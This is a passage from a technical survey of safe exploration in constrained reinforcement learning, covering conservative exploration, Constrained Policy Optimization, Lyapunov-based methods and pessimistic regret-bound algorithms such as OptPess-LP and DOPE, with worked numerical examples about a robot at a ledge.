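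*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from one-step problems to full decision processes. It gives two algorithms that, with high probability, never violate the condition during learning, and proves regret bounds showing that the agent still learns well despite this caution. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for continuous problems. Its algorithm checks the condition by importance sampling on its past episodes, much as Thomas and colleagues use importance sampling to test a policy before deployment.

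The condition applies to a running total, so good episodes can offset bad ones. According to *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023), most of this literature relies on running the baseline early to build up a surplus and using it to explore later. In the example, 900 baseline episodes would allow the agent to run 100 episodes in a row with zero reward. That may be acceptable for an advertiser, who can recover lost income, but if zero reward means that the robot has fallen, the surplus doesn't repair it. The 2023 paper instead requires the expected reward in every episode to stay close to the baseline's, so a surplus from earlier episodes can't be used to allow a long run of failures.

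## Limiting how far each policy update may go

An agent can also act throughout learning and change its policy only slightly at each update. If the current policy is safe and the next one behaves almost identically, its safety cost should be at most slightly higher. The agent then collects data with the new policy, measures its cost and updates again. Over many updates it can move far from the baseline without needing a log that already covers every state it will reach. The safety of each update depends on how much a small change in behaviour can add to the total cost.

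### The performance difference lemma

The cost advantage of an action compares it with what the current policy $\pi$ would do:

$$A_c^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) - V_c^{\pi}(s).$$

The cost advantage of an action $a$ under a policy $\pi$ is the extra cost expected if the agent takes $a$ once and then returns to $\pi$. A positive value means that the action is more dangerous than the policy's usual behaviour. The performance difference lemma adds up these one-step comparisons to give the exact difference in total cost between two policies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002) and derives it from a more general identity, but it also follows from a short calculation.

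Let the agent follow a new policy $\pi'$, and record the old policy's cost advantage at each step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. By the definition of $Q_c^\pi$, this advantage is on average

$$c_t + \gamma V_c^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_c^\pi(s_t).$$

If we multiply each of these by $\gamma^t$ and add them up, the term $\gamma^{t+1}V_c^\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels because it appears with a plus sign at step $t$ and a minus sign at step $t+1$. This leaves the discounted total of the costs $c_t$ minus $V_c^\pi(s_0)$. On average, the total is $J_c(\pi')$ and $V_c^\pi(s_0)$ is $J_c(\pi)$.

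The sum over time can be written as an average over states. Let $\nu^{\pi'}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi')$ be the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes these shares add up to 1. Then

$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^{\pi'},\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The robot from the earlier sections illustrates the lemma, and its episodes are short enough to ignore discounting. The baseline takes the detour and has an expected cost of 0. The learner turns onto the shortcut and steps fast. Turning has an advantage of 0.05 because the baseline would then cross the ledge carefully, with a 0.05 probability of falling. At the ledge, the fast step has an advantage of $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$. The two advantages add up to 0.2, the learner's true probability of falling.

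### Old data and new states

The lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits, but the agent only has data from the old policy so far, so it has to use the states that the old policy visited. The robot's old policy is the baseline, which never reaches the ledge, so the average includes the 0.05 for turning but not the 0.15 for stepping fast. The predicted cost of 0.05 is within the budget of 0.1, but the true cost is 0.2, twice the budget.

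The error is much smaller if the policy changes only slightly. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and, once at the ledge, steps fast with probability $q$. The true increase in cost is $0.05p + 0.15pq$, while the estimate from the old states is $0.05p$. With $p = q = 0.1$, the true increase is 0.0065 and the estimate is 0.005. The estimate omits $0.15pq$, which is a product of two changes because the robot must both reach a new state and behave differently there. This term shrinks faster than the policy change itself, so the old data give a good estimate of a nearby policy's cost.

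Kakade and Langford built a method called conservative policy iteration on this fact. It finds a policy $\pi'$ that looks better according to the old policy's advantages, but adopts only a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

They designed it to increase reward, but the arithmetic is the same for cost. If $A_{\max}$ is the largest expected cost advantage of $\pi'$ in any state, a bound that Achiam and colleagues later proved implies that using states from the old policy causes an error of at most $2\gamma\alpha^2 A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. Halving $\alpha$ divides this bound by four.

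For the robot, the mixture raises the cost by $0.05\alpha + 0.15\alpha^2$, which stays within the slack of 0.1 for any $\alpha$ up to two thirds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $A_{\max} = 0.15$, the bound's error term is $2{,}970\,\alpha^2$, which limits $\alpha$ to about 0.006. The bound is much stricter because it must hold in every environment with these figures, including one where a single different action leads to a long series of dangerous states.

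### Constrained Policy Optimization

A neural network is awkward to mix in this way, because the agent would have to keep every earlier network. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead changes the network's parameters and limits how differently it behaves afterwards. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one state is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

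This is zero when the policies agree, about 0.01 when the probability of one of two actions goes from 50 to 57 per cent, and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the old one never takes. So under this rule, as with SPIBB, a robot that starts out always taking the detour can never learn to take any other route.

At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest average reward advantage that meets two conditions:

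$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]\big] \le D_{\max}.$$

The first condition keeps the predicted cost of the new policy within the budget $d$. The second keeps the new policy close enough to $\pi_k$ for the prediction to be useful. The agent can estimate both from episodes it has just completed with $\pi_k$.

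Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2D_{\max}}\;\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is now the largest expected cost advantage of $\pi_{k+1}$ over $\pi_k$ in any state. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the lemma. The other arises because a small difference in actions at every step can change which states the agent visits for the rest of the episode. The limit is always $d$ plus the same kind of term, so the permitted violations do not add up from one update to the next, provided that the agent can find a policy that meets both conditions each time.

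### Testing the bound with numbers

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence limit of 0.01, the extra term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,A_{\max} \approx 1{,}400\,A_{\max}.$$

If the cost is a probability of failure, it can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless $A_{\max}$ is below about 0.0007. At the ledge, the fast step has an advantage of 0.15 over the careful one, so the bound stops being informative once an update moves about half a percentage point of probability from careful steps to fast ones.

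Even when the policies are close, $A_{\max}$ can be large enough to make the extra term large. A divergence of 0.01 allows a shift of about 7 percentage points of probability in each state. If the riskiest action leads to certain failure and the safest to none, this shift gives an $A_{\max}$ of about 0.07 and an extra term of 99. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a divergence limit of about 0.00001, which allows a shift of about 0.2 percentage points per update. The shift in a particular state can also be much larger than 7 points, because the limit applies to an average over the states that the old policy visits. A state it never visits has no weight, so the learner's behaviour at the ledge could change completely without counting towards the limit.

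In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 with the same divergence limit, which makes the extra term about 5,600 times $A_{\max}$. They also give a version of the update that adds a penalty for divergence to the cost condition. If the averages were exact and the first policy was within the budget, this version would keep every later policy within it too. They did not use it in practice because its steps would be too small. The bound that Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove for their conservative critic contains the same extra term, so it has the same weakness.

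### What the method achieves in practice

CPO also departs from its theory by approximating both conditions with simple functions of the network's parameters and estimating all the averages from samples. A step may therefore exceed the budget. If the agent can't find a policy that meets both conditions, it ignores reward and takes a step intended only to reduce cost. To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, and added this prediction to the cost.

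The experiments used two kinds of task. In the first, a simulated agent earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay within a narrower region, and each step outside incurs a cost of 1. In the second, it collects apples and avoids bombs, which incur a cost of 1 each. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, but the humanoid did only the first task. Cost budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10, and each result averages five or ten runs.

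In every task, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and then kept it close to there. A comparison method, which learned a multiplier on cost while training the policy, usually ended within the budget but often strayed above or below it during training. On one task, the four-legged robot was nearly within its budget until it learned to run, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier could. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. With a penalty of 1, the same robot accumulated very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

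One experimental result complicates the advice to overestimate danger. One method of calculating the cost advantages greatly overestimated how strongly cost responds to a policy change, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. The algorithm probably calculated that a tiny correction would bring the cost back to the limit, so it corrected too little.

The results suggest that CPO can keep average cost near a limit while the policy changes, which most methods at the time did not do. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on it. But the results don't show that CPO prevents harm during learning. CPO is an on-policy method, so it needs 50,000 to 100,000 new steps for each update. In the point mass's bomb task, where an episode lasts 15 steps, an agent that exactly met its budget of 0.1 bombs per episode would hit more than 300 bombs between updates.

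### A cost limit for every state

CPO has to keep its steps small because it checks cost only in the states that the old policy visits. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) checks cost in every state instead. In control theory, a Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls as the system runs, which proves that the system stays stable. Here the number is a limit on future cost, and the agent computes it from the safe baseline.

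The limit in a state is the baseline's expected future cost plus a small allowance $e(s) \ge 0$ for each state it passes through:

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(c(s_t,a_t) + e(s_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_0 = s\Big].$$

The allowances must be small enough that $L$ is at most $d$ in the starting state, so on average their total over an episode is no more than the slack. The simplest choice is to divide the slack evenly, so with a slack of 0.1 and episodes of 100 steps, each step gets an allowance of 0.001. Chow and colleagues choose the allowances with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

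The agent may then use any policy $\pi$ that satisfies, in every state,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big] \le L(s).$$

The inequality requires that, on average, the cost of this step plus the limit in the next state not exceed the limit in the current state. Applying it step by step from the start shows that the expected cost of the whole episode is at most $L$ in the starting state, and therefore at most $d$. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this as turning a constraint on whole trajectories into a constraint on each state. The baseline always satisfies the inequality, so at least one policy is always permitted. Once the agent finds a better policy, that policy can serve as the next baseline.

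For the robot, the baseline's expected future cost is 0 at the start and 0.05 at the ledge. If the start gets an allowance of 0.1, the ledge gets 0.05 and the detour gets none, the limits at the start and the ledge are both 0.1. The robot may turn onto the shortcut, because the limit stays at 0.1. At the ledge, it may step fast with probability $q$ as long as $0.05 + 0.15q \le 0.1$, so $q$ can be up to one third. This is the best mixture found in the first section, and the robot reaches it in one update, even though its route is entirely different from the baseline's.

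The result depends on how the designer divides the slack. If the designer allowed no slack at the ledge, the robot could take the shortcut only with careful steps. The one-third mixture would then violate the inequality, even though its total cost is within the budget. Chow and colleagues prove that their method always returns a policy within the budget, and that this policy is the best one under certain technical assumptions.

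The exact version of the method needs the true costs and transition probabilities, which an agent still learning what is dangerous does not have. For unknown environments, Chow and colleagues give two algorithms that estimate $L$ from experience. They report that these balanced reward and safety better than common alternatives on a two-dimensional planning problem. But the safety proof no longer applies if the agent's estimates are wrong, as they may be at a ledge the baseline never visits.

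*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to robots with continuous movements. In each state, the new policy's expected cost, calculated with $L$, may exceed the baseline's by no more than the allowance. One version of the method adjusts the network's parameters after each update until they meet this condition. Another adds a final layer to the network that corrects individual actions. A continuous problem has infinitely many states, so an algorithm can check the condition in only a sample of them.

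### Preparing for a worse policy nearby

A small policy update can still go in the wrong direction, especially early in training, when the agent has little evidence about which direction is right. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent chooses the direction. The method first looks for the worst policy within a small KL divergence of the current one, judged by reward minus a multiple of cost. It then calculates which parameter change would most improve that worse policy and applies the change to the current policy.

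The agent should prepare for a plausible bad case because it doesn't know its ideal parameters exactly. Mani and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the search radius corresponds to a level of pessimism. The radius is $z^2/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of independent samples behind the current policy and $z$ is the number of standard deviations that define the bad case. In their worked example, the radius is 0.005, which corresponds to the worst 5 per cent of cases after about 270 samples. After 10,000 samples, the same radius would correspond to ten standard deviations. In practice, they can't tell how many of an agent's samples are independent, so they keep the radius fixed and tune it by hand. The method therefore becomes more pessimistic as data accumulate, whereas a count-based margin becomes less pessimistic.

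They also calculate how the change affects the influence of a single action drawn from a bell curve. With the radius at 0.005, a rare action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30 per cent more influence on the update if it turned out badly, and 24 per cent less if it turned out well. The effect is reversed for common actions, so an action half a standard deviation from the mean has about 16 per cent less influence if it turned out badly. The formula also considers each action alone, while the real algorithm searches for one worst policy for the whole batch.

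Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing methods, including CPO, and tested them on two navigation tasks with 10 million steps of training and two walking robots with 5 million, running each combination five times. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every comparison. It also lowered the cost of the worst episodes, which an average can hide. Applying a similar change only to the critic did not make exploration safer and sometimes raised the cost. The comparison favours SHAPO somewhat, because the researchers tuned its two new settings but not the other methods' settings. Training began from a random policy, so the experiments measure how many failures SHAPO avoids while learning a good policy, but not whether an agent that starts out safe would remain so.

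### Learning near the baseline without leaving it

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that training must never visit an unsafe state. It meets this requirement by letting only the baseline act, as in the previous section, and uses closeness to the baseline to decide what the agent may learn from the data. The baseline must vary its actions while staying in the safe region, which the method assumes without proof.

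The agent learns the expected future reward $Q_r$ with a Bellman target that charges for KL divergence from the baseline. The policy it finally produces is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\tilde\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_r(s,a)/w}}{\sum_{b}\tilde\pi_0(b\mid s)\,e^{Q_r(s,b)/w}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on divergence and $\tilde\pi_0$ is the baseline with a little probability spread over all actions. Suppose the baseline takes the shortcut 1 per cent of the time, and the agent expects it to earn 0.5 more than the detour. With $w = 1$, the new policy takes the shortcut 1.6 per cent of the time. With $w = 0.1$, it does so 60 per cent of the time. The designer's choice of $w$ therefore determines whether the new policy stays near the baseline at all.

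To limit harm, the method relies on the baseline's low probability for dangerous actions. The formula includes no measure of harm, and there is no cost critic because the baseline never produces unsafe steps to learn from. Lim and colleagues point out that spreading some probability over all actions is harmless in training, since the altered baseline never acts. But the final policy inherits that probability, so it can take dangerous actions when it runs.

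The method was tested on two simple problems, with five runs each. The first is a frozen lake of 16 squares, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and can fall into holes. The new policy and ordinary Q-learning from the same data both did better than the baseline that collected the data, but Q-learning learned more slowly and less steadily. The lake is an easy test because the estimates for untried steps into holes stay at their initial value of zero, and every successful route is worth more than that. If each step had a negative reward, an untried action valued at zero could look like the best one.

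In the second problem, a cart has to keep a pole upright for 500 steps, and Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. The baseline was a network trained to imitate a standard controller. When the cart could only move left or right, the method reached the best possible score, while most of the comparison methods failed to learn or were unstable. Compared with other policies that earned similar rewards, its policies usually tilted the pole less and had fewer unsafe episodes. The strict requirement applies only to the training data, and the researchers still recorded some violations by the trained policies.

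The method did worst when the cart could apply any force within a range and the researchers had to estimate the baseline from recorded safe episodes. Its policies were overly cautious and earned little reward, and some comparison methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the estimated baseline. They also warn that an estimated baseline may take actions outside the safe data, so in this setting they never let it act and the agent learns only from the recorded episodes.

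## Choosing only policies that are safe under worst-case estimates

In an environment with few states, an agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state, add a margin of error to each estimate, and calculate the highest expected cost that a policy could plausibly have. It can then run any policy for which that cost is within the budget, even if the policy is very different from the baseline or the previous policy. The strongest proofs in safe exploration come from this setting. They show that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget, even when the agent must learn both the costs and the transition probabilities.

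### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu and colleagues named their algorithm OptPess-LP because it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, and finds policies by linear programming. The designer gives it a baseline policy $\pi_0$, that policy's expected cost $J_c(\pi_0)$ or an upper bound on it, the budget $d$, the number of episodes $K$ and the permitted failure probability $\delta$. Rewards and immediate costs lie between 0 and 1.

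Before each episode, the agent uses its records to estimate the transition probabilities and the average cost $\hat c(s,a)$ of each action in each state. It then computes a pessimistic cost

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + (1 + H|\mathcal S|)\,\beta(s,a), \qquad \beta(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{Z}{n(s,a)}}, \qquad Z = \ln\frac{16|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|HK}{\delta}.$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair at a given step of the episode, or 1 if there have been none. The first $\beta$ in the margin covers the error in the estimated cost. The remaining $H|\mathcal S|\beta$ covers the error in the estimated transitions, since each of the $|\mathcal S|$ next-state probabilities may be off by $\beta$, and arriving in the wrong state can change the future cost by at most $H$.

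Let $\tilde J_c(\pi)$ be the total of these pessimistic costs that policy $\pi$ would incur in the estimated environment. The agent chooses its next policy as follows:

1. If $\tilde J_c(\pi_0)$ is at or above the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the budget, $(J_c(\pi_0)+d)/2$, the agent runs the baseline.
2. Otherwise it considers every policy with $\tilde J_c(\pi) \le d$ and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward, which is the estimated reward plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

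The midpoint divides the slack in half, so when the agent leaves the baseline, uncertainty about the baseline uses up less than half of the slack. The rest is available for policies the agent knows less about. If the agent left as soon as $\tilde J_c(\pi_0)$ reached $d$, it might have no slack left to run any other policy.

The safety proof is short. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within its margin of the truth in every episode. When that holds, $J_c(\pi) \le \tilde J_c(\pi)$ for every policy at once, so any policy that passes the second test is within the budget. Liu and colleagues prove that on the same event the regret is

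$$\tilde O\left(\frac{H^3}{\kappa}\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|K} \;+\; \frac{H^5|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|}{\min(\kappa,\kappa^2)}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the slack and $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms. Total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

### Why regret grows as the slack shrinks

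The slack appears in both terms, for different reasons. The second term comes mainly from the time spent on the baseline, when the agent has to shrink its margin to below half the slack. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so halving a small slack makes this phase about four times as long.

The first term comes from the later episodes. The best safe policy $\pi^*$ may use the whole budget, so even a small margin makes it look too costly. Suppose pessimism adds $\Delta$ to its cost, and the baseline's pessimistic cost is at the midpoint. The agent can still run $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\gamma$ of episodes, chosen at random, and the baseline in the others, if

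$$\gamma(d+\Delta) + (1-\gamma)\Big(d-\frac{\kappa}{2}\Big) \le d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \le \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+2\Delta}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.05$, a slack of 0.1 allows $\pi^*$ half the time, and a slack of 0.01 allows it only 9 per cent of the time.

OptPess-LP makes up for this with a reward bonus of $(1+H|\mathcal S|)(1+4H/\kappa)\beta$, which is large enough that some permitted policy always has an estimated reward at least as high as the true reward of $\pi^*$. The regret in an episode is then at most the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the chosen policy's reward. The overestimate is proportional to $1/\kappa$ when the slack is small, and it shrinks as the agent revisits the same actions, which gives the $\sqrt K/\kappa$ in the theorem.

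### Paying for a trial at the ledge

With a slack of 0.1, the robot can try the shortcut in one episode out of ten, whatever the risk. If it always steps carefully at the ledge, it takes about 290 episodes, as calculated earlier, to make the 29 crossings without a fall that bring a 95 per cent upper bound on the risk below 0.1. If it falls once, it needs 46 crossings, which take about 460 episodes.

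The robot can go faster by using what it learns on the way. After ten clean crossings, the upper bound is 0.26, so it can take the shortcut with probability $0.1/0.26 \approx 0.39$ and still be within the budget. If it updates this probability after every crossing and never falls, it completes the 29 crossings in about 87 episodes on average. S-OPS, an algorithm described by Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, uses a mixing rule of this kind. It runs a candidate policy with probability

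$$\frac{d - J_c(\pi_0)}{w - J_c(\pi_0)}$$

whenever the candidate's pessimistic cost $w$ is above the budget. This probability is always greater than zero, so the agent can start to explore almost at once.

The figures of 29 and 46 assume that the robot fixes the number of crossings in advance. Suppose the true risk is 0.1, and the robot checks after 29 crossings and, if it has fallen once, again after 46. It has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing the first check and a 2.5 per cent chance of failing the first but passing the second, so its chance of wrongly accepting the shortcut is about 7 per cent instead of 5. Each further check raises that chance. OptPess-LP allows for repeated checking by including the number of episodes in $Z$, which widens every margin.

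A ban on ever entering danger would forbid the trial. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) defines safe actions by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action is safe if its immediate cost is below a limit and every state it can lead to is safe, and a state is safe if it has at least one safe action. If every action costs 1 in the fallen state, that state is unsafe. Both steps at the ledge can lead there, so the ledge is unsafe, and so is the turn onto the shortcut. No amount of slack changes this, because the rule does not depend on how likely the fall is.

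### What the proof costs

The margin that makes OptPess-LP's proof work is very wide. Consider a problem with 4 states, 2 actions, 5 steps per episode and a slack of 0.5, and let $K$ be ten million and $\delta$ be 0.05. Then $Z = \ln(5.12\times 10^{11}) \approx 27$, and $1 + H|\mathcal S| = 21$. To make the calculation as favourable as possible, assume that the baseline goes through the same state and action at each step in every episode, and that its estimated costs are exactly right. After $n$ episodes, the margins add up to $5 \times 21 \times \sqrt{27/n}$. This has to fall below half the slack, so

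$$n > \left(\frac{105}{0.25}\right)^2 \times 27 \approx 4.8 \text{ million}.$$

The agent therefore runs the baseline for nearly half of its ten million episodes, even though it is assumed to know the baseline exactly. With a slack of 0.1, it would need about 119 million episodes, so it would never leave the baseline.

Most of this comes from not knowing the transitions. If the agent knew them and needed only the $\beta$ for the cost, the same calculation would give about 10,800 episodes.

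The agent still has difficulty after it leaves the baseline, because it has learned nothing about actions the baseline never takes. An untried action has a pessimistic cost of about 109, although no episode in this problem can cost more than 5. With 0.25 units of slack left, the agent can take that action in only about one episode in 435. S-OPS caps the pessimistic cost of a whole episode at 5, so with a zero-cost baseline it could run an entirely unknown policy in one episode out of ten from the start. The reward bonus is just as inflated. Even after ten million visits, it is about 1.4 per step, which is more than the largest reward a step can give.

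### From known transitions to narrower margins

Earlier work avoided most of this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows the transitions. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) is motivated by the example of a Mars rover that can predict where it will move but does not know which places are hazardous. Its algorithm, C-UCRL, learns rewards and costs during one long run without resets, divided into rounds. In round $k$, the agent follows the baseline for a fixed number of steps $h$, updates its estimates, and then follows the best policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is acceptable for $(k-1)h$ steps. The baseline therefore takes up $1/k$ of the steps in round $k$.

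With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy C-UCRL runs meets the limits on average cost, and the algorithm's regret after $T$ steps grows as $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Roughly, the exponent arises because C-UCRL runs the baseline for about $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ steps. If only these steps reliably provide data on every action, the margins shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, and adding up errors of that size over $T$ steps gives $T^{3/4}$.

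C-UCRL also assumes that the baseline can eventually get from any state to any other. A robot that always takes the detour violates this assumption. Zheng and Ratliff leave open how to guarantee that some policy passes the pessimistic test in the first round. In practice, they run the baseline until a policy passes.

OptPess-LP removed the assumption of known transitions, and later work has mostly tried to make its margins smaller. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP for the first time and called its performance "singularly bad". The algorithm kept using the baseline policy for very long stretches because its pessimism about cost outweighed the reward bonus that encouraged exploration.

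Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism. It keeps a set of transition models compatible with the data and plans with the most favourable one. This alone would be unsafe, because a policy that is within the budget in the favourable model might exceed it in reality. The pessimistic costs therefore include a margin at least as large as the possible difference between the policy's cost in that model and its real cost. DOPE also uses a sharper statistical bound for the transitions, which gives a smaller margin when the outcome of an action is predictable. It runs the baseline for a number of episodes fixed in advance, which grows as $1/\kappa^2$, then switches to its own policies.

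Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on small simulated problems. In one, an agent moves around a circle of three states for six steps with a cost budget of 3. In another, a wireless station sends video to a device that can store up to 20 packets, and the agent must avoid an empty buffer while using the fast, higher-cost service for no more than half of the ten steps on average. The baselines were deliberately cautious, with a cost one fifth of the budget. Over 20 runs of each, both DOPE and OptPess-LP stayed within the budget throughout, while an algorithm without pessimism went well over it. DOPE stopped using the baseline much sooner than OptPess-LP and lost less reward. Baselines that used more of the budget lowered DOPE's regret slightly.

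Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, found a gap in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the transition margin never grow, but DOPE's margin depends on the estimated probabilities and can grow when new data change them. They repaired the proof with a margin that depends only on the number of visits, then proved a better regret bound for their own algorithm, DOPE+. Earlier proofs allowed an unexpected next state to change the future cost by up to $H$ at each of the $H$ steps. The total cost of an episode is at most $H$, so changes this large cannot happen at every step of the same episode. Accounting for this reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

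The table lists the leading term of each regret bound and the number of episodes spent on the baseline in the four-state example. The last column follows from the margins in the papers, under the same favourable assumptions as before.

| Algorithm | Leading term of regret | Baseline episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^3\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}/\kappa$ | 4.8 million |
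| DOPE, original margin | $H^3\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}/\kappa$ | 55,000 |
| DOPE, repaired margin | the same | 4.1 million |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}/\kappa$ | all 10 million |

DOPE's original margin is far smaller here because the baseline's transitions are perfectly predictable, and the repair loses this advantage. DOPE+ performs worst despite having the best regret bound, because its margin includes a term of $10^4H^2|\mathcal S|^2$ times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. After ten million visits, this term still adds about 200 to the cost of each step, so no policy passes the pessimistic test. The term hardly matters when $K$ is enormous, which is the case the regret bound describes. An engineer could replace it with a smaller number, but the safety proof would then no longer apply.

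Yu and colleagues also compare their regret bound with a known lower bound for unconstrained problems, which is of order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|K}$. This lower bound also applies to constrained problems, because a problem whose costs are always zero is effectively unconstrained. When the slack is a constant fraction of $H$, the regret bound of DOPE+ matches the lower bound except for a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$.

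All of these bounds grow with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) replaces that number with the number of features in a linear description of the environment, and still guarantees zero violation. One term of its regret bound again grows as the inverse square of the slack.

### Using a small slack to find a larger one

The slack of the given baseline may be much smaller than the largest slack any policy could have. A delivery robot's existing controller might cost 0.09 against a budget of 0.1, while a slower route would cost almost nothing. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for such a policy and then uses it as the new baseline. Let $\rho$ be the largest slack that any policy has. The search repeats four steps:

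1. From optimistic cost estimates, the agent finds the policy that might have the most slack. The slack it appears to have is an upper estimate of $\rho$.
2. From pessimistic estimates, it works out how much slack this policy has at the very least.
3. If that is at least half the upper estimate of $\rho$, the policy becomes the new baseline and the search ends. The search also ends if the original baseline already has this much slack.
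4. Otherwise, the agent mixes the candidate with the original baseline, using the rule from S-OPS to stay within the budget, until it has run the candidate once. It then updates its estimates.

With high probability, the search finds a baseline with a slack of at least $\rho/2$, and every episode during the search stays within the budget. S-OPS then runs with the new baseline. Ignoring the size of the environment, the total regret is of order $\sqrt K/\rho + 1/(\kappa\rho)$. For the delivery robot, $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\rho$ is about 0.1. The factor on $\sqrt K$ falls from 100 to 10, and the one-off term is about 1,000, compared with 10,000 for a term of $1/\kappa^2$. The robot at the ledge would gain nothing, because a baseline that never falls already has the largest possible slack.

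MA-OPS also works when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the cost distribution stays the same. Its bound grows with $H^3$, which is faster than the $H^{2.5}$ in the bound for DOPE+.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm can improve how regret depends on $K$, $\kappa$ and $\rho$, except by logarithmic factors. Their argument for the one-off part of the regret uses a one-step problem with three actions: a safe baseline action that earns little, and two others that earn more. In one world, the first of these two has a slack of $\rho$ and the second exceeds the safety budget. In the other world, they are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must choose a policy that is within the budget in both, so it can give the two actions a total probability of only about $\kappa/\rho$. Each try provides information proportional to $\rho^2$, because the costs in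 the two worlds are close when $\rho$ is small. The agent therefore gains about $\kappa\rho$ of information per episode and needs about $1/(\kappa\rho)$ episodes to tell the worlds apart. Until then, it mostly uses the baseline and loses reward.

This result quantifies how much a small slack slows learning. Better statistical methods can reduce the factors that depend on the size of the environment, and perhaps the huge constants, but an agent that must be safe in every episode will still learn slowly if it starts with little slack.

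### Exploring before there is a reward

An agent can also use its slack to learn about the environment before it is given a task. Huang and colleagues study this problem, called reward-free exploration, for an agent that knows the cost of each action but not the transitions. After exploring, the agent receives a reward function and possibly a new safety constraint, and must produce a good policy without collecting more data.

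The SWEET method follows the same pattern as OptPess-LP. For every policy, the agent computes an upper bound $U(\pi)$ on the error in its estimate of the policy's total cost or reward. Adding $U(\pi)$ to the estimated cost gives a worst-case cost. The agent explores around the baseline until the baseline's worst-case cost is below the safety limit by some margin. From then on, it considers every policy whose worst-case cost is within the limit and chooses the one with the largest $U(\pi)$. It stops once that largest $U(\pi)$ is below a threshold.

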